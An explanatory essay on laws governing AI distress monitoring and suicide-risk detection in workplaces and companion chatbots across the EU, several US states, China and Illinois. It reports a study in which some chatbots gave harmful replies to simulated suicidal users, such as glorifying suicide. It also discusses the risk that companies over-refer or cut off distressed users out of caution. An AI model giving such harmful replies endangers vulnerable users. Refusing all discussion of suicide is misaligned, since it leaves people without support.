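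The same court has accepted secrecy in narrow circumstances. In López Ribalda v. Spain (2019), it found no violation when a supermarket that was losing a lot of stock put hidden cameras above its tills for ten days without telling staff about them. In its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator that criticised Samaritans Radar, also accepts covert monitoring only in exceptional cases, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct. It expects senior managers to authorise the monitoring and keep it short and targeted.

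Distress monitoring doesn't fit these exceptions, under which the regulator allows hidden monitoring only of suspects and only briefly. Dana's employer doesn't suspect her of anything, and the monitoring has no natural end. An employer that hid it so that staff would keep confiding would be secretly monitoring everyone indefinitely.

New York has a much simpler rule. Since May 2022, private employers that monitor phone calls, email or internet use have had to give new staff written notice, get them to acknowledge it, and post it where everyone can see it. Connecticut and Delaware already had similar laws. The New York notice must warn that monitoring may happen "at any and all times and by any lawful means", which is so broad that it tells workers very little. An employee who signed it in 2023 would apparently get no further notice if her employer added a distress classifier in 2026, because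 the old wording already covers it.

Before companies use software that replaces human judgement in decisions such as hiring and dismissal, California privacy regulations require them to explain it. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but companies have until January 2027 to start complying with this requirement. It wouldn't apply to a distress flag that only brought up a helpline number.

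### What counts as emotion recognition in the EU

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Under the act, biometric data come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give faces, voices, gait, heartbeat and keystrokes as examples.

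According to the guidelines, software that infers emotion from the content of a text isn't an emotion recognition system, but software that infers it from the way someone types is. For example, if Dana types that she won't be here by spring, a classifier that reads the sentence isn't covered by the definition. A classifier that inferred how she felt from how long she hesitated before "spring" would be.

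The definition also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a system that alerts a sleepy lorry driver isn't covered. Software that detects a frown or a raised voice is covered only if it infers from them that someone is unhappy or angry. The act's examples of emotions include sadness and shame, and the guidelines say that the list isn't complete and that "emotion" should be read broadly, so distress would almost certainly qualify.

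The definition of biometric data is less settled. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, counts data as biometric only if they allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The AI Act's definition omits that condition, so the Commission applies the broader definition to emotion recognition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* objects that one of the act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, ties the concept to the GDPR's. On that narrower reading, software that detects despair in a voice but can't identify the speaker might fall outside the rules.

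The other uncertainty concerns suicidal intent. The act's definition of emotion recognition covers emotions and intentions, but its workplace ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the ban covers software that infers an intention, such as a plan to resign or to attempt suicide. The Dutch data protection authority thinks it does, and the Commission's guidelines also say the ban should be read to include intentions. That reading seems better for distress monitoring, because software that detects suicidal intent in a voice probably does so by detecting despair. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

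### The ban in workplaces and schools

Since 2 February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The legislators gave two main reasons. They doubted that the technology works, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and they thought workers and students were in too weak a position to protect themselves from it.

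The Commission reads "workplace" broadly, to include virtual workspaces, cars and temporary sites. The ban protects contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees, but not customers. A call centre may therefore use software to detect anger in a caller's voice, but not to track the feelings of the employee who answers. In education, the ban covers all ages and includes online teaching. A school therefore can't use cameras to look for depressed pupils, though this ban wouldn't stop it from scanning their typed essays for signs of depression.

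The Commission's guidelines exclude most distress monitoring by companies from the medical or safety exception, even if its purpose is to protect people. Under the guidelines, therapeutic use means the use of medical devices that carry the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. General monitoring of wellbeing or stress doesn't qualify, and the guidelines specifically state that a system to detect burnout or depression at work remains prohibited.

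The safety exception covers life and health but not property. To rely on it, an employer must have an explicit need, limit the system's scale and duration, check whether something less intrusive would work, and use the data for nothing else. The guidelines give the example of an employee who handles dangerous machines or chemicals, for whom high stress could cause an accident. The employer may measure her stress to prevent accidents but can't use the results to assess her performance.

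Because suicide endangers life, an employer could still argue that screening for it is a safety measure. The argument is weak when the screening covers a whole office, because the employer could instead offer counselling, publicise a helpline or train managers to ask how people are, all of which are less intrusive than analysing every voice. It would also be hard to explain why screening for suicidal feelings is allowed when screening for depression isn't.

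The ban could leave some distressed workers unnoticed, because people who hide distress in their words might still reveal it in their voices. But the software's accuracy is in doubt, so it may not find these workers without wrongly flagging many others, and at work a mistaken flag could reach the person who decides on promotions.

### What Article 50(3) requires

Outside workplaces and schools, the act generally permits emotion recognition but requires notice. Under Article 50(3), which has applied since 2 August 2026, organisations that use such a system ("deployers") must inform the people exposed to it. The duty also covers recordings that the system analyses later. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

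The required notice can be short. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say the deployer must tell people that they are exposed to an emotion recognition system, but doesn't have to give the reason or say whether the system also uses their information for other purposes. The notice must be clear, accessible to people with disabilities, and available no later than the first exposure. It can use text, speech, icons or a combination. One of the Commission's examples is a pop-up before a computer game, telling players that the game records their faces to capture their emotions.

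The act requires deployers to inform people "of the operation of the system", which could mean either how it works or simply that it is running. The Commission evidently takes the second view. Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, seems to expect more. The English version of its *AI systems for biometric categorisation and emotion recognition* says deployers must tell people *how* the system operates.

On that view, a companion app could comply by displaying "This app analyses your voice to detect emotions." This would truthfully tell Dana that the app monitors her, but it would give her little help in deciding what to say, because it omits that a flag could lead to human review or a call to her sister.

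The rule could also affect crisis lines. The Commission says the workplace ban doesn't cover software that analyses callers' voices on emergency calls, because the callers aren't at work. But a European helpline that used software to detect despair in callers' voices would still be using emotion recognition, so it would presumably have to tell callers by the time the analysis began. It would also need safeguards to avoid analysing its own counsellors. The article's exception for systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes wouldn't apply, because the helpline would be looking for suicide risk, not crime.

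### The delay to the high-risk rules

The act classifies emotion recognition systems it doesn't ban as "high-risk", which brings further duties such as risk management and human oversight. Article 26(7) also requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition and the other uses listed in the same annex.

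The delay didn't change the start date of Article 50(3) or suspend the workplace ban. A factory that lawfully measures stress around dangerous machines must therefore already tell the people exposed to the system, but the act's separate duty to inform their representatives hasn't started. According to the guidelines on banned practices, employment law already requires employers introducing such technology to consult workers or their representatives in line with national procedures.

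The new regulation may have left a loophole. For high-risk systems already on the market before the new date, the AI Act applies to operators only if the design changes significantly from that date on. The bans and some rules for public authorities apply regardless. Since every permitted emotion recognition system is high-risk, a deployer could argue that an older one needs no notice under Article 50(3). The Commission allows no such exemption in its answers to common questions, where the only grace period it recognises under Article 50 is for marking AI-generated content. A court would probably agree with the Commission, because otherwise the notice duty would have applied to almost no systems when it started in August 2026.

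### A wellbeing assistant that reads text and then listens

Suppose Dana works for an insurance company in Dublin that gives staff a wellbeing assistant, and staff type to the first version. She asks it for help planning her holidays and adds that she won't be here by spring. The classifier flags the message to the company's occupational health nurse. To her employer, the message could mean that Dana is suicidal, moving abroad or about to resign.

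Because the software uses only her words, it isn't an emotion recognition system, so neither the ban nor Article 50(3) applies. The assistant's provider must make sure she knows she is talking to an AI, unless that is obvious, but the AI Act doesn't currently require anyone to tell her that the assistant looks for distress. That could change in December 2027 if the company also uses the assistant to monitor or evaluate its staff's behaviour, because the act classifies systems intended for that purpose as high-risk even if they don't use biometric data.

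The company then adds a voice mode that checks employees' tone for signs of distress. This version is an emotion recognition system in a workplace, and the guidelines' examples of prohibited uses include digital assistants that measure employees' anxiety. Even if the company fully explained the system to every employee and had them sign the explanation, it would still risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover.

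| | Assistant reads typed words | Assistant analyses tone of voice |
|---|---|---|
| **Emotion recognition under the AI Act** | No | Yes |
| **Workplace ban** | Doesn't apply | Applies, unless the medical or safety exception does |
| **Notice under Article 50(3)** | Not required | Required if an exception makes the use lawful |
| **Notice to workers and representatives under Article 26(7), from December 2027** | Required if the system is meant to monitor or evaluate staff | Required if an exception makes the use lawful |
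| **Notice under the GDPR** | Required | Required |

The answer could change if the voice mode turned speech into text and the classifier read only the transcript. The system would then probably be treated like the typed version, since it would ignore how Dana sounded. Dana couldn't tell whether the classifier was analyzing her voice or only the transcript, because the conversation would be the same either way.

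The ban depends just as much on the employer's role. If Dana spoke to a companion app she had chosen herself, at home and for her own purposes, the ban wouldn't apply but Article 50(3) would. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) note that language-based AI companions aren't high-risk as such, but may become so if the provider intends them to infer emotions from voice or video calls. The draft treats a smartwatch that monitors mood as high-risk even if only the wearer sees the results, so keeping a distress score private doesn't take a system outside the definition.

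The distinction between words and voice makes sense if the main worry is unreliable science, because inferring feelings from a face or voice is considered especially unreliable. It makes less sense as a way to protect privacy. Dana's typed sentence could reveal more about her state of mind than a tremor in her voice, and she can control what she types only if she knows that a system is checking it for signs of distress.

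### What data protection law adds for text

The GDPR fills much of this gap because it covers personal data in any form. When the insurer collects what Dana types, it must tell her why it uses the data, on what legal basis, who will receive it and how long it will be kept. It must also tell her about her rights, including the right to see her data and have errors corrected. If software alone made a decision with serious effects on her, the insurer would also have to explain the logic behind it. A notice for the typed version might read: "This assistant checks what you write for signs of distress. If it finds any, it alerts the occupational health nurse, never your manager. We delete the record after 30 days, and you can ask to see or correct it."

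That is far more useful than the one-line notice that satisfies Article 50(3), though it still doesn't tell Dana that the system has flagged her. She could ask for her record and point out that she is moving to Lisbon, but the company normally has a month to answer, and the nurse will have called by then.

The company may also need a specific exception in the GDPR to make the inference at all. As with Facebook's suicide scores, that depends on whether the result is health data. In the 2022 Budapest Bank case, described by the Future of Privacy Forum, Hungary's data protection authority examined the bank's use of software to analyse emotion in the voices of customers and employees. It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions and found that the employees' subordinate position required a separate weighing of interests. But it treated the results as ordinary personal data rather than health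 data.

A score for suicide risk is more likely to count as health data than a score for annoyance on a customer service call, because its purpose is to find people whose mental health is in danger. The chance that the score is wrong doesn't matter much. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, the EU's Court of Justice treated orders for non-prescription medicines as health data, even though the customers might have bought them for someone else. A company that says its software finds people at risk of suicide can't easily claim that the results reveal nothing about their health.

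If the score is health data, Dana's explicit consent could in principle make its use lawful. But consent must be freely given, and European regulators doubt that employees can usually give it freely to an employer, for the same reason that employment law starts by requiring notice. The other likely legal grounds are national employment law and occupational medicine, where a professional bound by secrecy handles the data. An assistant that reports to an occupational health nurse is therefore much more likely to be lawful than one that reports to the personnel department, and staff would have more reason to trust it.

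The EU has a stricter rule for people who find work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers. Under a directive that member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, platforms can't use automated monitoring to process data on these workers' emotional or psychological state. The rule covers more than biometric data, so a delivery platform would break it by scanning couriers' typed messages for distress, while the insurer may be able to scan Dana's. There is no obvious reason why a courier needs more protection from such a scan than an office worker does.

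### How workers see emotion monitoring

Research on workers' views supports the legislators' concern about power. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023), in *Emotion AI at Work*, interviewed 15 American workers about software that infers emotions. The workers saw it as a deep violation of privacy. The study also found that workers may respond with "emotional labour", which means managing the feelings they show because the job demands it. Many employees already do this for customers, and monitoring could make them do it for the software too. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but if it happens, a wellbeing assistant could end up measuring how well workers manage the feelings they show.

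Corvite and colleagues asked 395 American adults open-ended questions in *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (2023). Some saw possible benefits, such as better support for wellbeing, but 32% reported or expected none for themselves. About half (51%) worried about privacy, 36% mentioned the risk that an employer would accept a wrong inference without question, and a third feared unfair decisions about their jobs. Respondents raised these concerns without a list to choose from, so the true shares are probably higher.

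One participant with several health conditions expected that just knowing about the analysis would harm their mental health. This is a poor reason for an employer to keep the analysis secret, because the participant objected to the analysis itself, and secrecy would only have kept them from objecting. Employers can more easily address the fears about wrong inferences and unfair decisions by keeping the results from managers, letting staff correct them, and saying so in the notice. Workers would still have to trust the employer to do this, so the promise would be more convincing in a collective agreement that their union could enforce.

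## Laws that require companion chatbots to detect suicidal talk

The EU's rules on emotion recognition don't cover classifiers that read only typed text, but several American states and China now require some companies to use something similar. Their laws oblige operators of companion chatbots, which simulate an ongoing personal relationship, to detect suicidal talk and respond to it. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025), New York became the first state to regulate these products on 5 November 2025, and California followed in January 2026. Both states require the operator to show a suicidal user a helpline notice, but not to tell her that software flagged her.

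### The helpline notice in New York and California

Section 1701 of New York's General Business Law prohibits operators from providing an AI companion without a protocol to make "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing" suicidal thoughts or expressions of self-harm (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). When the system detects either, it must show the user a notification with a referral to a crisis service such as 988.

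Suppose Dana tells a companion app in New York that she wants to die. The app complies if it replies, "If you're struggling, call or text 988." It doesn't have to tell her that a program classified her message, what the program inferred, whether the company keeps a record, or whether an employee may read the chat. The section also doesn't limit what else the operator does with the classification.

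New York does require operators to remind every user, at the start of each session and at least every three hours, that the companion is a computer program and can't feel human emotions. Dana would therefore learn several times a day that she is talking to software, but not that the software is checking her for signs of suicide.

California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) requires operators to have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing suicidal or self-harm content. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. Operators must publish "details on the protocol" on their websites. From July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. The report must include the number of referral notices issued in the previous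 calendar year and the protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts.

SB 243 doesn't require the operator to tell Dana about the flag, the inference or any human review. She could learn some of this in advance from the published protocol, if she looked for it on the company's website, but the law doesn't define "details". Since the required protocol concerns what the chatbot produces and when it refers users to help, a company could arguably describe the helpline notice at length and leave out the employees who read flagged chats.

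The referral counts will be hard to interpret. Of the two hypothetical classifiers compared earlier, the less accurate one flagged about five times as many people, although both found the same number at risk. If each flag led to one notice, the less accurate classifier's operator would report about five times as many referrals and might look more diligent. Design choices can also change the count. For instance, once Claude's banner has appeared, it does not reappear for about two hours, so one long crisis may produce a single notice.

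The state could tell the two classifiers apart if operators reported how many flags were right. But under SB 243 the report "shall include only the information listed" in the law, and error rates, human reviews and calls to the police aren't on the list. The restriction was probably meant to protect users' privacy, because the same sentence bans personal information. Read literally, it also keeps the most useful totals out of the report, although operators can still publish them elsewhere.

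It is also unclear which products these laws cover. New York's law covers a system only if it remembers earlier conversations, asks emotional questions without a prompt, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. California's covers a chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) suggests that definitions like these may cover multipurpose assistants even if companionship isn't their main function. California's law could therefore apply when Dana asks a chatbot for help with a lease, because its definition depends on what the chatbot can do, not on why she opened it.

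### What other states will add in 2027

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI, detect suicidal talk and refer users to help. In Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, the law covers any chatbot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses, so it is harder for providers of general assistants to argue that they are exempt.

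The laws differ more in what operators must publish. Gluck's comparison sets out the provisions of three of them, and New York's can be added from its own text:

| | New York | California | Oregon | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | November 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| **Helpline notice to a suicidal user** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Published protocol** | No | On the website | On the website | On the website and in the app |
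| **Published referral counts** | No | Yes, through a state office | Yes, in a yearly report | Yes, on the website and in the app |
| **Notice that the system flagged the user** | No | No | No | No |

Washington comes closest to requiring advance notice. Operators there must disclose inside the app which safeguards they use to detect suicidal thoughts, so users can learn about the monitoring without searching a company website. The provision doesn't specify where in the app, so a page three menus deep would presumably satisfy it. A link in the helpline notice would be much more useful, because users would see it when they had a reason to read it.

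Oregon's law requires operators to provide "additional intervention" if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a helpline number, but Gluck points out that it doesn't define the term. Operators must design the intervention using clinical best practices, and it could be a second, warmer message, a human reviewer or a call to someone else. Dana could read the operator's published protocol before she confided anything, but the operator wouldn't have to tell her when she had moved from the first step to the second. Tobey and colleagues note that Colorado and Georgia also require escalation procedures for repeated or severe signs of crisis.

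Some states will also require operators to detect more than suicidal talk. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists Connecticut and Rhode Island as covering harm to others or imminent violence, and Georgia and Washington as covering self-harm related to eating disorders. A woman in Seattle who tells a companion about skipping meals may set off the same system as one who writes about suicide. She would not learn this from a reminder that she is talking to an AI. In Connecticut, a user flagged for violence has reason to worry about the police as well.

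California requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts but sets no accuracy standard. An operator could choose a respected clinical scale, apply it badly to short chat messages, and still claim to comply.

### Required alerts to parents

California will legally require the alerts to parents that OpenAI and Meta introduced voluntarily. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI the year before. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and could be held liable for failing to act. According to an analysis written for the California Legislature before the bill passed, operators would have 12 hours to notify the parent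 after a connected child's account showed a substantial risk of harm.

The law also requires notices to children. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) says these tell children that they are interacting with AI, but it mentions no notice about the alert to a parent. With a deadline of several hours, the operator could tell the teenager about the alert at once, ask whether it had misunderstood them, and still reach the parent the same evening.

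SB 1119 may eventually produce better public information than SB 243. It requires operators to undergo independent audits of their child safety measures. The audit reports stay confidential, but according to a summary by the bill tracker GovBuddy, *SB 1119* (2026), the state's attorney general will publish a yearly report on them from 2028. That report could include how often alerts to parents were mistaken, if auditors collect the figures.

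A New York law signed on 28 October 2026 and due to take effect on 1 January instead bars companion chatbots from using about a dozen "unsafe" features with anyone under 18. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) mentions flattery, encouraging secrecy, and suggesting that the chatbot is a real person with feelings. These rules concern how the chatbot behaves towards children, so they do little to explain how the operator monitors those children.

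### China's draft and final rules

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft required providers to be able to recognise a user's state and assess her emotions and her dependence on the product. If she clearly stated that she was going to attempt suicide or harm herself, a person had to take over the conversation and the provider had to contact her guardian or emergency contact.

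The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026, and several of these duties had changed, as a comparison with City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the final text (2026) shows:

| | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessing emotions and dependence** | Explicit duty | No explicit duty to assess, but a duty to act on extreme emotions and signs of dependence |
| **Clear signs of suicide or self-harm** | A person takes over the chat; the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact; no human takeover required |
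| **Who gives a contact at registration** | Minors and older people | Users in general |
| **Users who pose a serious safety risk** | The provider restricts or ends their service and reports to the authorities | No such duty; the rule now concerns risks in the service itself |

Removing the explicit duty to assess emotions probably changes little in practice. A provider that finds a user showing extreme emotional swings must promptly generate calming content and encourage her to seek help, and it can't find those swings without assessing her emotions in some way. Removing the human takeover matters more, because software alone could now decide that a user is in danger and start the process that ends with a call to her family.

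The provider doesn't have to tell users much about this. It must make clear that they are interacting with AI and, after every two hours of continuous use, remind them how long they have been using the service. If it detects excessive dependence, it must show a prominent reminder, such as a pop-up, that the content comes from an AI. The reminder doesn't have to say that the system has detected dependence, so Dana might not know why it had appeared, as with ChatGPT's model label.

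The Chinese rules also don't require the provider to tell the user before or after it contacts someone. Having to name an emergency contact at registration gives users some advance notice, since most would guess what the contact is for. But they might not guess that the rule also covers serious financial loss. If a man tells his AI companion that he has just lost his savings, the company could call his brother. Unlike OpenAI's Trusted Contact, the Chinese rules don't guarantee the user a choice, a human review or a warning.

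China's general privacy law separately requires companies to explain how they use personal data, which fills part of the gap. Users can also copy or delete their chat histories, and providers can't share chats with third parties unless the law allows it or the user agrees. Providers with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must give the provincial regulator a safety assessment that includes how they identify and respond to people in extreme situations. The assessment resembles California's report, but the rules don't require anyone to publish it.

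Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says the rules are unlikely to apply to foreign providers. The rules exclude work assistants and question-answering services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, when a violation harms someone's life or health. New York's attorney general can seek about $15,000 for each day of a violation.

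### Why Illinois restricts emotion detection in therapy

Illinois took almost the opposite approach in August 2025. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act allows licensed therapists to use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, but not to detect a client's emotions or mental state. A therapist who records or transcribes sessions and uses AI to help with them must tell the client in writing what the AI is for and get the client's consent.

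Dana's companion app in New York must therefore look for signs that a therapist's software in Illinois may not look for. The two rules can be reconciled. A therapist is present and trained to judge how she is doing, so software that assessed her mood might only distract him or encourage him to rely on it. When she writes to a companion app at three in the morning, nobody else is there to notice the signs.

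That difference justifies detecting distress in one setting and restricting detection in the other, but it doesn't justify telling companion app users less. The Illinois client is told in writing that AI is processing her words and agrees to it, even though a professional with a duty of confidentiality is in charge. The companion app's user has no such professional, and New York doesn't require that she get an equivalent explanation.

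### How well chatbots recognise a crisis

The laws assume that companion products can recognise suicidal talk. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by comparing two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, with four general chatbots. Most of the team work at Singapore's media and technology regulator. They tested eight versions in all, because Character.AI was included as three characters, a best friend, a therapist and a bullying cheerleader.

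The team wrote profiles of six invented users, from a teenage girl to an elderly widow. A language model played each user in 20-turn conversations. In half of the conversations the user had passive suicidal thoughts, and in the other half an explicit plan. The team ran ten conversations for each combination, 960 in total, through the products' public interfaces between May and July 2026.

A second language model, GPT-5.4, then judged the transcripts. It recorded whether each reply recognised how serious the risk was, and counted harmful behaviours such as glorifying suicide or acting as a substitute for professional care. These are some of the results, in percent:

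| Product | Fully recognised passive thoughts | Fully recognised a plan | Conversations with at least five harmful behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.3 | 100.0 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 96.7 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 10.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 82.5 |
| Character.AI, three characters | 61.7 to 88.3 | 16.7 to 28.3 | 85.0 to 92.5 |

The companion apps fully recognised the risk in 49.4% of conversations, compared with 92.7% for the general chatbots. Replika showed at least five harmful behaviours in 76.7% of its conversations. Even the two safest products, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, showed at least one harmful behaviour in nearly half of their conversations.

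Surprisingly, several products seemed worse at recognising an explicit plan than a passive wish to die. Part of the drop may come from the scoring. A chatbot that missed a single message about a plan or an attempt could score no higher than "partially recognised" for the conversation, however well it handled the rest. That rule rarely matters when the user has no plan. Character.AI's drop is steep enough that a real weakness seems likely, particularly since its harmful behaviours also became more frequent at that stage.

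Recognition didn't guarantee a safe reply either. Grok fully recognised the danger in 85% of its conversations, but it behaved harmfully at least five times in nearly as many conversations. General chatbots with higher recognition rates gave only slightly fewer harmful replies (correlation −0.165). A law that regulates only detection and referral would not cover most of what went wrong in these conversations.

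The referral rate, the result closest to the legal duty, was 5.4% for the companion apps and 82.9% for the general chatbots. Nepal and colleagues found a referral in every conversation, but they didn't test consumer apps. Liao and colleagues also write that no mandatory safety standards for companion chatbots exist, which overlooks the New York and California laws. Both laws were in force during the tests, but the low rate doesn't prove that anyone broke them, because the conversations were set in Singapore and an app may behave differently for American users. The judge also worked from transcripts, so it might not have counted a banner displayed outside the chat.

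The study has two further weaknesses. Six experts reviewed the definitions in the scoring guide, but that review did not check how GPT-5.4 applied them, and GPT-5.4 comes from the same company as one of the products it judged. More importantly for notice, every invented user was suicidal, so the study can show how often chatbots miss a crisis but not how often they see one where none exists. A user who gets a helpline notice can't learn from these figures how likely the system was to be right about her. A repeat test should include people like Dana, whose remark about spring has an innocent explanation.

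### Whether companies should be liable

Critics, including the law professor Jess Miers, object that mandated referrals interrupt people who want to talk. Some people may confide in a chatbot because they know about the helpline and don't want to call it. If they write that they want to die and get a phone number in reply, they may feel that even the chatbot is turning them away.

The New York law doesn't require that outcome. An operator can show the number and let the conversation continue, as several chatbots did in the refusal study. The wording of California's law gives Miers more support. Operators must describe in a yearly report their protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation". The legislature probably meant to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide, in line with the rest of the law, but a cautious company lawyer could read the phrase as an instruction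 to end any discussion of the subject.

Liability could make companies even more cautious. Under SB 243, someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Because a missed referral might lead to a lawsuit and an unnecessary one costs almost nothing, companies have an incentive to lower their threshold for referring users. This is tolerable for a helpline notice, which a user can ignore, but more troubling under SB 1119, where a mistaken flag could alert a child's parents.

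Lawsuits against companies under California's SB 243 may be hard to win. The law requires operators to maintain a protocol for handling suicidal talk, so one missed message might not be a violation. The person suing must also show that the violation caused her injury, and the company would reply that giving her a crisis line's phone number would not have prevented it. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

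Supporters of a broader duty of care want courts to ask whether the company took reasonable care of the user, not only whether it displayed a notice. They argue that voluntary measures have failed, and there is a good deal of evidence for that. OpenAI wasn't yet searching chats for signs of self-harm in early 2025, when ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users. The companion apps in the Singapore test did badly more than a year later. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, but no court has yet decided whether that is true.

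The industry is divided over SB 1119. OpenAI supported the bill. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless lawmakers amended duties the coalition considered too prescriptive. TechNet, a trade association, was concerned about overlap with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network argued that the costs would fall disproportionately on start-ups.

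The drawback of a duty of care is that a company can't be sure in advance what will satisfy it. Some companies would respond by banning the subject of suicide altogether, and Miers's worry would come true on a larger scale. But the Singapore test gives a strong reason to go beyond notices. Grok usually recognised that the user was in danger, so it would mostly have complied with a rule about detection, yet most of the harm came from what it said next. A court applying a duty of care could take those replies into account. It could also treat cutting off a distressed user as a failure of care, which would give companies less reason to do it.

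Better wording would meet part of Miers's objection without changing the law. An operator in New York or California could write, "Our software detected words that may be about suicide. Nobody at the company has read this chat. You can call or text 988, and you can also keep talking here." An operator that uses human review would have to replace the second sentence with "An employee may read this chat." Neither state requires that sentence, but many users would want to know this before typing more.

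## Whether disclosure makes people at risk hide their distress

Adding "An employee may read this chat" to a helpline notice may discourage some of the people the operator wants to help from writing about their distress. How many it discourages depends partly on whether they already expected this, since a notice affects what people write only if it changes their expectations.

### What chatbot users already believe

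Many people who confide in chatbots are unsure who can read the conversation. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 American adults who used general chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. Seven assumed that health regulations such as HIPAA, the US health privacy law, protected their chats. Seventeen had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used the data, and thirteen said they never read privacy policies. Thirteen worried that employers, insurers or other outsiders might see what they had written.

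A notice would worry some of these people and reassure others. Someone who thinks her chats have the same protection as therapy would learn that they don't. But one participant assumed that the company probably sold anything she wrote about her mental health. She might say more if the company credibly promised that only trained reviewers read chats, and only flagged ones. Detection itself may not be people's main concern. Nine participants wanted chatbots to recognise mental health conversations automatically, so that the chatbots could then offer more privacy.

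The interviews took place in August and September 2024, before OpenAI began searching ChatGPT conversations for signs of self-harm. News stories about arrests have probably made some users warier since then.

*A Conditional Companion* (Purohit and Heuer, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people in the UK who had conditions such as depression or anxiety and used chatbots for support. One had "actively withheld information" from his therapist but felt freer with ChatGPT because it wouldn't judge him. Others didn't want to burden friends or relatives. People like these could easily stay candid after being told about a classifier, since it doesn't judge them either. A notice about human review is more likely to make them hold back, because it tells them that a person may read what they write.

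Some participants wanted more intervention, including guidelines and clear routes to human help, and opposed a ban on using chatbots for mental health. One woman thought it would help if ChatGPT could tell her therapist how she was feeling, because the therapist would know sooner. If a company offered to alert someone she had chosen, she might well welcome a notice explaining this.

Both studies recruited paid volunteers who already used chatbots for support, so neither included people who had avoided them because of privacy concerns. Purohit and Heuer also excluded people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, some of whom might find a notice about monitoring especially alarming.

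A notice can also create a new worry. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 354 American chatbot users to imagine a chatbot with a particular privacy control, such as a delete button. Each participant rated four of nine controls. Deletion made people most willing to use the chatbot for emotional support. They were much less willing when the control let them opt out of having their chats train the model (the odds of a higher rating were 0.31 times those for deleting a conversation), and they felt least protected with this control. Many participants apparently hadn't thought about training until they read about the opt-out.

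A notice about distress monitoring could backfire in the same way, but this study is limited evidence that it would. Its statistics compare each control with deletion, so they don't show that the opt-out made anyone less willing than no control at all. None of the nine controls concerned distress monitoring, and no participant was in a real conversation. However, one participant valued being able to delete chats because too much honesty about mental health "could lead to the police showing up at your house". Some users already fear consequences like this, and if the operator says nothing, they have to guess what it does.

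### Three things a notice can change

Suppose that Dana isn't moving to Lisbon and really is thinking about suicide. She could hold back because she dislikes anyone monitoring her, because she fears what a flag would lead to, or because she knows what to leave out. Each kind of knowledge could also encourage her to write more:

| What Dana learns | Why she might write less | Why she might write more |
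|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring exists** | The chat no longer feels private | Somebody may notice if she is in danger |
| **What may follow** | She fears a police visit or a call to her family | She finds out that the usual result is a helpline number |
| **The criteria** | She can avoid the remarks that lead to an alert | She finds out that passing thoughts don't lead to one |

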